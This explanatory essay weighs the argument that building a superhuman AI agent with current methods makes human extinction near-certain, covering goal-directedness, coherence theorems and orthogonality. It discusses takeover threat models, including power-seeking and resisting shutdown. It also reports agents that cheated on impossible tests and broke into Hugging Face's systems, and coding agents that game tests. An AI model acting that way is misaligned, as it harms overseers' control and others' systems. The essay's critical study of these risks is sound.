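# Does building an AI agent smarter than its makers make catastrophe near-certain?

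## The claim and the terms it depends on

The idea that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, or permanently take control of the future from humans, is older than the technology that now prompts the worry. Many who take the danger seriously consider it a risk of uncertain size. A smaller group argues that catastrophe is close to certain if anyone uses methods like today's to build an AI agent that far surpasses human ability. The best-known defenders of this claim are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Nate Soares, its president. They made the case to general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.

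Yudkowsky and Soares hold a minority view even among people who study the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) attribute the expectation of extinction by default to "a small but vocal contingent of pessimists". They advise readers to take the arguments as aiming to show that their conclusions are plausible, not proven or very probable, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue for very high probability.

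### The thesis and its qualifiers

The book's thesis, as quoted in a Lawfare review, is that every person on Earth will die if "any company or group" creates a superintelligence by means of "anything remotely like current techniques", while knowing about as little about how AI works as people do at present.

The claim is conditional, and its condition covers "any company or group," regardless of who they are. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that covers the same ground as the book, states that the outcome is the same for a private company or a military, a democracy or a dictatorship. The reasoning is that an ordinary weapon belongs to whoever makes it, but a superintelligence would be an adversary in its own right, so its builder would not "have" it in any useful sense. If that is correct, it defeats the common argument that responsible people must build superintelligence before irresponsible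 people do. The claim also differs from worries about misuse, because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

"Anything remotely like current techniques" refers to the practice of training very large neural networks automatically. The claim covers more than chatbots. A question-and-answer page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that language models might never reach superintelligence, but that other approaches may do so soon. The claim doesn't cover all possible AI, because MIRI expects that in principle there are ways to build a system without the defects it describes. It is hard to say how much the word "remotely" includes. If it includes every descendant of today's methods, however improved, then the claim is very strong, and evidence about present systems supports it only weakly. If a few years of progress in safety research would put developers outside its scope, the claim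 could be true without ever applying to anything that anyone builds.

The phrase about present understanding refers to what engineers know about the systems they train. They can measure how a model behaves but mostly cannot explain why it made a particular choice. If the field kept its techniques but understood its systems much better, it would no longer meet the book's condition, although MIRI doubts that better tools for looking inside models would be enough. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares repeated both qualifiers and added a time limit, speaking of building such a system "anytime soon".

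Since the claim is conditional, accepting it does not commit anyone to thinking that humanity is probably doomed. A calculation with invented numbers shows the gap. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to superintelligence arriving by methods like today's, a 30% chance to its arriving by methods different enough to fall outside the claim, and a 20% chance to nobody building it at all. Suppose this person also puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% in the first case and 20% in the second, and ignores every danger other than AI. The overall probability is then

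(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.45 + 0.06 = 0.51.

So a person can be 90% sure of disaster if the machine is built and still think the world's chances are about even. If the same person comes to believe that a treaty will probably hold, and so gives the three cases 10%, 10% and 80%, the total probability of disaster falls to 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11, even though their view of how dangerous the machine would be hasn't changed.

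People in this debate often trade a single number, "p(doom)", and the calculation shows why a listener learns so little from that number. In a thread reprinted in the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky asks instead for "action-conditional doom", the probability of doom given some course of action, and observes that two people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world. The post recommends at least separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the risk all things considered. One commenter objected that the first figure could badly overstate the real danger, because techniques will have changed by the time superintelligence is built. That possibility is the 30% branch of the example, and someone who thinks most of the probability belongs there can grant Yudkowsky and Soares their thesis and remain fairly hopeful.

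### How sure its advocates are

MIRI does give a number. Without an aggressive near-term policy response, its research leadership would put the likelihood of human extinction at "upward of 90%". It is easy to read this as the probability that a superintelligence kills everyone once somebody has built it, but the stated condition is different. It is that governments do not act, and so the figure already allows for whatever chance there is that companies try to build a superintelligence and fail. If extinction can come only by way of the machine, then

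P(extinction | no policy) = P(built | no policy) × P(extinction | built, no policy).

The product of two probabilities can exceed 0.9 only if both exceed 0.9. Someone who gave the companies a 95% chance of succeeding would need to give the conditional claim about 95% to reach 90% overall (0.9 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.947). MIRI's confidence in the conditional claim must therefore be somewhat higher than its published figure.

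The claim stops short of certainty. In the book's online supplement, on a page headed *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, the authors deny that the title expresses "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is raising a vial of poison to their lips. The shout is right even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, and in the comparison the miracle cure leaves the friend paralysed from the neck down. Most of the exceptions the authors have in mind are also terrible, so "upward of 90%" does not imply a nearly 10% chance of things going well.

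Critics sometimes overstate the claim. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on its own title, "We do not mean that as hyperbole", and says its authors believe AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines. The quotation is fair, but the attribution is unfair because the last part of the book covers how governments could prevent anyone from building such machines. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) points out that the "if" in the title is deliberate.

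In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares base their high confidence about an unprecedented event on a distinction between hard and easy calls. It is hard to predict which moves a strong chess engine will play, but easy to predict that it will beat an amateur. They hold that humanity's fate after superintelligence is also an easy call, even though the route to it is unknowable. The distinction is sound, but whether this call is easy depends on the premises behind it.

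### What counts as an agent smarter than its makers

MIRI's essay defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI's shorter *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* instead compares it with "humanity" in all strategically relevant activities. The difference matters because a system could outdo every individual person at every task and still be weaker than eight billion people with their institutions, factories and armies. The claim is easiest to defend when the comparison is with humanity as a whole, since a system more capable than everyone combined would, almost by definition, be very hard to stop.

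"Smarter" also needs a definition. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to do two things, prediction (anticipating what one will observe) and steering (bringing about some outcome over others). Good predictors with the same information tend to agree because there is only one reality to check them against, but good steerers can pursue opposing outcomes, as when two equally skilled generals fight for opposite sides. The definition doesn't require consciousness or any resemblance to a human brain. Yudkowsky and Soares admit under *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* that they cannot formally define *general* intelligence, and say they are unsatisfied with this.

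The most careful definition that one can apply to actual systems comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The definition requires three properties.

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy.
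- Agentic planning: it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A system with this property is an *agentic system*, or AI agent.
- Strategic awareness: the model it plans with is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

Carlsmith deliberately keeps the planning condition loose. A system meets it if it behaves enough like a planner that treating it as one yields the right predictions. It need not maximise anything or have simple or long-term objectives, and it can consist of many smaller parts that do no planning of their own. Thermostats and forest fires do not meet the condition, because they produce outcomes without planning for them. Nor does a language model that only writes out a business plan on request, because it does not use the plan to choose its own actions. As a rough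 test, a system has strategic awareness if it could work out, about as accurately as a person, what would follow if it resisted being shut down, and if it uses that knowledge when it plans.

A chess program meets one of the three conditions. MIRI uses Stockfish, the leading chess engine, as its standard example of goal-directed behaviour. Stockfish plays to win throughout the game and changes its tactics when an opponent interferes. By Carlsmith's standard, too, game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are agentic planners. But winning at chess confers no power, and the program models only the board. It has no representation of the computer it runs on or the person who might switch it off. Stockfish shows that relentless pursuit of a goal can be harmless when the domain is small enough.

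Corporations are a more awkward case. A large aerospace company designs aircraft that no individual could design. It plans, and its managers know very well what more money and influence would let it do. Taken literally, it seems to meet all three conditions. Carlsmith excludes companies by stipulation, counting any agent made up mainly of people as human, while noting that this "need not imply: innocuous". Carlsmith's reason is that companies surpass individuals mostly at work that can be divided among many people, and remain limited by human abilities and, to a degree, human values. That seems right, but people have lived for centuries alongside agents more capable than any one of them, so superiority over individuals cannot be enough for catastrophe. Advocates of the conditional claim need two features that companies lack: a mind with no human parts to object, resign or report to the authorities,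 and an advantage over human organisations as well as their members, since the makers of an advanced AI are themselves a corporation.

Most AI agents already in use consist of a language model inside a loop. The model reads a task and writes out a next step, ordinary software executes the step and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February of that year, describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and as more capable and reliable than before but still prone to basic errors. They have improved a great deal since, and by the end of 2026 the best of them were outperforming human experts at some kinds of mathematics and AI research. Such agents satisfy the planning condition on any reasonable reading. They are close to meeting the capability condition or partly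 meet it, depending on how strictly one takes Carlsmith's remark that the system should more or less fully automate the tasks in question. They meet the first half of the strategic awareness condition, since a current model can explain at length what shutting it down would mean for its task. Whether it uses that knowledge in forming its own plans has to be tested by experiment.

None of this makes a current agent a superintelligence, which would have to be better than humans at everything that matters. So the two definitions cover different systems. Carlsmith's definition includes machines that may not be especially threatening on their own, and Carlsmith doubts that any single level of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. MIRI's describes a machine that nobody has yet observed. Evidence from today's agents bears directly on the kind of system Carlsmith describes, but applying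 it to MIRI's requires an argument that what holds at one level of ability will still hold far above it.

Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest example, but a future in which people survive and permanently lose control of their own affairs may also count. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares make the narrower claim that everyone would die. An argument could therefore establish that AI systems would take over without proving that everyone would die.

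### How developers make a model

Several of the later disputes depend on how engineers produce a modern AI system. A model is a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a huge amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. After each prediction, an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more probable. After billions of repetitions, the model produces fluent text and has encoded a great deal of knowledge.

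Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* describes two further stages of training that shape how the model behaves. Developers first train it on curated examples of the behaviour they want. They then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare the model's answers and training shifts it towards the ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning can also work without human judges. As BlueDot Impact's *How does AI learn?* explains, developers specify what counts as success, such as a high score in a video game, and the system discovers how to achieve it. This kind of training turns a text predictor into a system that can work through a long task.

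Developers choose the data and decide what to reward, and training adjusts the weights to whatever arrangement earns the reward. No one writes a goal into the machine at any stage. MIRI describes AIs as "grown", not designed. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, who compared designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. Nobody in the debate disputes this description, but people disagree about what it implies for the goals a trained system ends up with.

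### Where the argument came from

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) starts its history of the subject with Alan Turing. The idea that made the subject urgent came from the mathematician I. J. Good, Turing's colleague in wartime codebreaking. In 1965, Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design an even better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to remain under control.

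Yudkowsky took up this condition. His early writing, from around 2000, was hopeful about engineering a friendly superintelligence, but his 2008 paper "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" emphasized how easily the attempt could go wrong. That same year, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same things along the way, including resources and self-preservation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built on both lines of work in a 2012 paper, which set out two theses that the debate still relies on. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public.

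These authors wrote mostly before large neural networks dominated the field, and critics have complained that the argument changed as the technology did. Carlsmith sees some truth in this but thinks the core argument has stayed the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they would have reason to disempower people. Carlsmith's version leaves out sudden leaps in ability and the mathematics of utility maximisation, and gives a much lower probability of catastrophe than MIRI's. After ChatGPT's success in 2023 brought the subject to public attention, MIRI moved much of its effort from research to public communication. The 2025 book, part of that effort, reaches the same conclusion as before but relies more on how developers actually train their models.

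### The five premises

The first two of Carlsmith's six premises are that dangerous systems will become feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build them. The conditional claim assumes both in its "if" clause. That leaves an argument about what happens next, which can be set out in five steps.

1. The system would pursue goals. To succeed at long and difficult tasks it would have to steer persistently towards particular outcomes, whether or not it had anything resembling human desires.
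2. The goals would be the wrong ones. *Alignment* is making an AI pursue what its makers intend. Present methods would fail at this, and the result would be a *misaligned* system, one that pursues something else.
3. Wrong goals would lead it to seek power, which here means acting to gain or keep control over people and resources in ways its makers did not intend. Control is useful for almost any goal, and people who might interfere are an obstacle to most.
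4. Humans would lose the resulting conflict, and they would not survive losing it.
5. There would be no second try. Engineers normally make new technology safe by watching it fail and correcting the fault. The first time anyone runs an AI that is able to take over is the *first critical try*, and if alignment fails then, nobody will be in a position to correct it.

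## Would a system this capable pursue goals?

By MIRI's definition, an AI shows goal-oriented behaviour if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. The first premise therefore doesn't require a machine to have desires, feelings or consciousness, and it would be easier to dismiss if it did. An observer could test for the behaviour by putting an obstacle in the system's way and watching whether it reaches the same result by another route.

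The chess engine Stockfish passes this test, yet nobody supposes that it cares about winning. It searches through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move that scores best. It looks determined because it repeats this procedure every turn.

### Why long tasks call for persistence

MIRI holds that any system able to complete a long enough task must pursue goals. Suppose an AI has three years to build a factory. Suppliers will go bankrupt, a permit will come late, and prices will move. Nobody can plan for every setback in advance, so the system needs general skill at foreseeing obstacles and getting round them. It also needs a disposition to keep using that skill until the factory is finished, because a system that lost track of the task in the second month would fail however clever it was. A system with both already fits MIRI's definition. MIRI therefore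 calls long-horizon problem-solving "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour, and expects companies that want AI for long projects to end up building systems that pursue goals.

MIRI observes that people who said ChatGPT did not seem to be pursuing anything also tended to say it was bad at long projects, such as writing a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. MIRI thinks the two observations are connected, and cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that did more long-term planning than its predecessors and was also more tenacious.

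The argument is sound up to a point, but it conflates persisting through setbacks with persisting when told to stop. A competent building contractor works around a late delivery but also stops work when the client cancels the job. Finishing the factory requires working around setbacks and is compatible with a willingness to stop. MIRI thinks that willingness would not last in a powerful AI, because "the exact same mechanism" that gets a system past ordinary setbacks would also lead it to treat people who interfere as obstacles. Success at long tasks does not establish this further claim.

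### The argument from coherence

An older, more mathematical argument seemed to supply what was missing. It starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s about choices between *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent *maximises expected utility* if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the agent always picks the lottery with the highest probability-weighted total. If an outcome has utility 10 and getting nothing has utility 0, a 50% chance of the outcome scores 5, so the agent would trade that chance for a certain outcome with utility 6. According to the theorem, an agent's preferences fit this pattern if and only if they meet four conditions.

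- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it still does when someone mixes each of them with the same third lottery Z in the same proportion. That is, it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z for every p between 0 and 1.
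- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

The usual argument that a machine would meet these conditions is the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent with faulty preferences worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers a car to a boat, a boat to a caravan, and a caravan to a car, and will pay $100 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with the car and $1,000. It pays $100 to exchange the car for the caravan, $100 more for the boat, and another $100 to get the car back. It now has the same car but only $700, and two more rounds would leave it with $100.

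The coherence argument generalises from such cases. An agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to throw away things it values. A sufficiently advanced AI won't do that, so it will maximise expected utility. Writers on AI safety usually went on to infer that it would gather resources and resist shutdown.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, examined the theorems these writers cite and found that none supports the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve agents losing what they value. Money-pump arguments do, but they are not theorems, because each depends on assumptions about how the agent will behave.

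Thornley's main target is Completeness. If someone is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes them prefer it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and Completeness rules such gaps out. A money pump is supposed to show why an agent should not have them. Suppose an agent holds the egg plus $100. It has no preference between that and the album, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may swap again and end up with the egg but without the $100.

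An agent can escape this pump by never choosing anything it likes strictly less than something it has already turned down. The agent has turned down the egg plus $100, so it keeps the album. Thornley proves that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. The most systematic money pumps for the other three conditions are in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. They all assume Completeness, so an agent with gaps in its preferences can resist those too.

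Thornley shows that an agent could be arbitrarily capable and never waste anything it values, yet still not maximise a utility function. The car owner still made a mistake, and the result doesn't show that AI systems will have gaps in their preferences.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had earlier argued that even if advanced AI maximises expected utility in the theorem's sense, it need not pursue anything in the world. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains his point, any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above all others. A machine that prints random digits maximises utility if the sequence it happens to print has utility 1 and every other sequence has utility 0, but nobody would call it goal-directed or need to fear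 it. A reply on the same forum, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that this is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

Training is the most likely connection between the theorem and goal-directed AI. Developers reward results, and a system that wastes effort going in circles gets worse results than one that doesn't, so training should favour preferences about outcomes over bizarre preferences for particular strings of digits. This seems right, but it means the reason to expect goal-directed AI is what developers reward, and the theorem adds little to that.

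Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, at first disagreed with Shah, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that the arguments do show a pressure towards such behavior, even if they prove nothing about where a system ends up. A year later Grace was less sure where the pressure leads. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, rate bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. Suppose it notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, and corrects this by valuing them the same. Its preferences are still circular. Grace thinks such repairs are probably rarer than ones that help, but a muddled system that edits itself using its own judgement need not arrive at anything sensible.

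### Maximisers and looser agents

Much of the disagreement so far comes from using "goal-directed" to mean very different things. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) distinguishes these meanings. At one extreme is a strict utility maximiser, which always does whatever best promotes its utility function given its beliefs. Such a system has a reason to control anything that helps it influence what it values, which for many goals means everything. Even goals that look compatible then conflict. An agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube could agree to make red cubes, but only until there is too little energy for both projects.

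No physical system is a strict maximiser, because the calculations are intractable. Every real system is what Grace calls a *pseudo-agent*, which pushes towards some outcome without consistently taking every chance to bring it about. Pseudo-agents lie on a spectrum, with an ordinary thermostat near one end. A thermostat that also opened and closed the windows would be further along. A system that rebuilt the house, paid for research and acquired a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit would be near the other end.

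The drive to gain control is a feature of systems at that far end. A system can make an outcome more likely across many situations and still pass up most of the opportunities that a maximiser would take. Grace imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They make strategic plans and forecast business conditions, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains, because that isn't part of the pattern of behaviour their designers gave them.

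Grace also doubts that the market will push systems to be maximally goal-directed. Customers want to give a system an objective and have it work out the steps, which favours some goal-directedness. But if maximisers tend to cause havoc whenever their objective is slightly wrong, customers will see small cases of this first and will pay for tamer systems. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in ways no one foresaw.

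MIRI's argument is strong at the tame end of the spectrum, though. Grace's clearest example of a loose agent is a house-tidying machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes, with a fixed movement for every position of its body. It has no tendency to become more single-minded, but, as Grace says, it also can't find a new route when circumstances change. It therefore couldn't carry out the kind of long project MIRI describes in an unpredictable world. Any agent that could must be further along the spectrum. Grace places humans not very far along it, yet finds them close enough to maximisers to be alarming. So there is a lot of room between the reflex machine and the mining empire, and an AI could be dangerous well before it reached the maximiser end.

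### The stadium builder

The most precise criticism of MIRI's essay concerns the step from "this AI does useful long projects" to "this AI behaves as goal-directed agents in general do". The forum post *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* compares this step to a silly inference about how many children a stranger has. The number is a non-negative 32-bit integer, a standard computer format that runs into the billions. The supposed conclusion is that the stranger almost certainly has more than a million children, because fewer than one in 2,000 such integers is a million or below.

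The mistake is to replace what one knows (we are counting children) with something vaguer that follows from it (we are dealing with an integer in this format), and then to reason from the vaguer description alone. The post calls this *diagnostic dilution*. It can be harmless, as when one reasons that doctors can prescribe medicines, so a doctor can probably prescribe Ozempic. The same reasoning gives a false answer for vets, who can also prescribe medicines, because it ignores the fact that they are vets.

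Now let X stand for "this AI builds football stadiums by itself", Y for "it shows goal-directed behaviour", and A for "it tries to eliminate agents that threaten it". X implies Y because the AI would have to deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate with planning authorities, and spend the money on the stadium instead of a statue out front. None of this supports A, since a stadium can be built without eliminating anyone. The argument for A relies instead on the instrumental convergence thesis, which is about goal-directed agents in general. That thesis yields a high P(A|Y), the probability of A given Y. But if we know X, the relevant probability is P(A|X), which could be far lower.

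The author considers two ways to defend the conclusion. The first is that an AI that has to build under military, legal or computer attack would need to deal with threats. The author regards strong AI in wartime as a real worry, but not one central to MIRI's case. The author doubts the second, which is that a clever enough and somewhat goal-directed system might generalise and pick up the traits of goal-directed agents in general. A stadium could be built by a team of AI systems that had each proved themselves on smaller jobs, or by a system that had practised in a detailed simulation. In both cases, what the systems had learned to do would account for all the goal-directed behaviour the job required. To the author, coding agents seem to support this doubt. They work hard to make code pass its tests, and sometimes cheat, but in the author's experience they have never talked users into easier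 specifications or looser tests, which would serve the same apparent goal.

One commenter tried to limit the damage with a short proof. If X implies Y, every case of X without A is also a case of Y without A. So the share of Y cases that are both X and not A cannot exceed the share that are not A:

P(not A|X) × P(X|Y) ≤ P(not A|Y), and therefore P(X|Y) ≤ P(not A|Y) / P(not A|X).

Suppose 95% of goal-directed systems would try to eliminate threats, so that P(not A|Y) = 0.05, but only half of stadium builders would, so that P(not A|X) = 0.5. Then stadium builders can make up at most 0.05 / 0.5 = 10% of goal-directed systems. If 80% of stadium builders were harmless, meaning they wouldn't try to eliminate threats, the maximum would fall to 0.05 / 0.8, or about 6%. Dilution misleads badly only when the specific case is a small and unusual part of the general one, such as family sizes among 32-bit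 integers. The commenter thought systems doing long projects were the standard example of goal-directed systems. If they made up 60% of the class, at most 0.05 / 0.6, or about 8%, of them could be harmless.

The post's author replied that small shares are easy to find here. On this view, the case for instrumental convergence rests on a vague distribution over possible agents, and the behaviours that complete any given task or list of tasks are a tiny part of that distribution. But the commenter meant the whole class of systems that do long projects, which need not be tiny.

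Both are right about part of this. The inequality is valid, but all its probabilities have to refer to the same population. If the population is every goal an agent could conceivably have, a high P(A|Y) has some theoretical support, but the systems people would actually build may be a small fraction of that population, and they could be mostly harmless without violating the inequality. If the population is the AI systems people would build, those that work on long projects may well make up most of it, but nobody has shown that 95% of that population would eliminate threats, and assuming so assumes the conclusion. The objection is therefore a valid criticism of the argument in MIRI's essay, but it isn't evidence that capable AI would be safe.

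Other commenters thought a stadium was the wrong example because building one has an end point. An AI that aims to run a stadium at the greatest possible income could always earn more, for example by making match tickets the standard currency. They also argued that people know how to build stadiums and can check the result. For a task such as eliminating all diseases, people would not know which components to test or how to build the simulation, and the system might have to create further AI systems that no one understood. The author answered that even eliminating disease would consist of superb but recognisable science, negotiation, project management and office politics, and would still not involve getting rid of people. The author also replied that the commenters who raised open-ended aims were proposing goals, not tasks. Supposing that an AI ran a stadium profitably for years does not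 settle what it wanted, or whether it wanted anything.

### Whether an AI can want anything

A blunter objection is that computers don't want anything. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a computer science blog, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed. But it questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

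Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, used to make a similar argument. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, he argued mainly that an AI would need wants in order to want to kill everyone, and that it was not clear it would have any. He began to study the subject after agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calls his old objections "layer-1" arguments, the kind that occur to people first and have well-known rejoinders. He remains very uncertain how large the danger is, but he no longer relies on the objection about wants.

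The change is partly in what Gowers means by "wants", which is now "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", where the aims result from training. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* compares this with saying that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in. Gowers puts the probability that AI has wants in this sense at "basically 100%". As evidence, he cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, many of them facing test problems that were impossible as set, kept looking for ways to cheat and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

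Gowers is plainly right under this definition, but the definition is so broad that even Stockfish, a chess engine, has wants. Cheung writes Gowers's reasoning as a product of three probabilities: that AI has wants, that it wants to kill us if it has any, and that it can kill us if it wants to. If the first is nearly 1, what people were really disputing when they argued about wants has to be settled in estimating the second.

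In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry separates two senses of "goal" and thinks the weaker gets mistaken for the stronger. Evolved creatures have goals in the stronger sense, with drives that stay the same across situations, a sense of self and a deep impulse to preserve it. Digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context. Boudry traces the difference to natural selection. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings understands nothing, but its genes have a stake in the deception because it affects how many copies of them survive. A language model that misleads a user has no such stake. Boudry writes that it will sit idle forever if nobody asks it for anything. He accepts that AI systems left to replicate and compete in the wild might evolve their own drives, and he would ban their release for that reason.

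That is a good argument against expecting machines to be selfish or ambitious as animals are. It is much weaker against MIRI's case, which never relied on selfishness. Stockfish also sits idle until somebody starts a game, and then it plays to win. People will not leave powerful AI idle, and one of Boudry's readers pointed out that the tasks they give to agents keep getting longer. Boudry more usefully suggests that an AI's goals depend on context. If so, the system may persist only until the task ends or someone withdraws it.

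### The version that survives

A system that can carry out long and difficult projects will almost certainly pursue goals in one sense. While it works on a project, it will keep steering towards an outcome and look for ways round whatever stops it. A superintelligence could do this over years. This conclusion doesn't depend on the coherence theorems or on whether machines have feelings.

No one has proved the strong version of the claim, that any sufficiently capable AI must maximise something across the whole future. An AI could be able to pursue any goal on request without having a goal that applies all the time. Time limits also matter, because an AI whose goals all expire within a week would have little use for control of the planet. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess has no reason to start saving up to invest in better chess-playing.

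A single aim would be enough for catastrophe if it reached far into the future, had no point at which it counted as finished, and was held firmly enough for the AI to override an instruction to stop. The first two features may well arrive by request, since customers have every reason to ask for long-running, open-ended work such as running a company. No one will ask for the third, and whether it appears anyway depends on what training puts into the system.

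## Would its goals be the wrong ones?

The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. It is the standard reply to people's frequent objection that a superintelligence would be too clever to do something as stupid as turning the planet into paperclips. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. If a programmer reversed the scores in a chess engine, for example, the same search would choose moves that lead to defeat. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may soon lose its intelligence.

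### What the thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are logically possible, so we can't infer from it how probable any of them are. Similarly, novelists of any level of talent can write about any subject, but we can't infer from this what most novels are about. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes. Yudkowsky, in a long list of difficulties on MIRI's website, draws a modest conclusion from the thesis, that "AIs are not automatically nice".

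Other people draw stronger conclusions from the orthogonality thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers slide from "a bad goal is possible" to "a bad goal is quite likely", and then to "intelligence and goals have nothing to do with each other, so a bad goal is almost certain". In a small poll reported in the post, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 respondents chose the correct reading. The post suggests several ways capable AI could end up with acceptable goals more often than not. The simplest is that nearly all developers want such goals, so if these are not much harder to instil than others, most AIs will have them. Bales and colleagues, crediting the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, make the related point that human intentions,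 training materials and technical limits will all constrain the goals of real systems.

Some critics reject even the modest version. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved to serve survival, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That may well be true of organisms, but the values that shape a spider's intelligence are not human ones. A link between intelligence and values of some kind is therefore little reassurance.

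### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) make a more careful objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the case for danger to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but think the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In their view, an AI would need general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities and more, to escape human control, while the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find efficient means to a given end.

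Müller and Cannon argue that neither meaning works for both premises. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, and a machine that exceeds people in every domain should be able to do the same. A purely instrumental system, such as a chess program, has no information about anything beyond its board, and they doubt that it could threaten humanity's existence. They accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

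The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip maker could ask itself whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would judge the answer by the only standard it has, which is how many paperclips would result. It would therefore normally keep its goal. Häggström allows exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changes its goal. Häggström also leaves some questions unsettled about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Bostrom's answer is that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp such facts.

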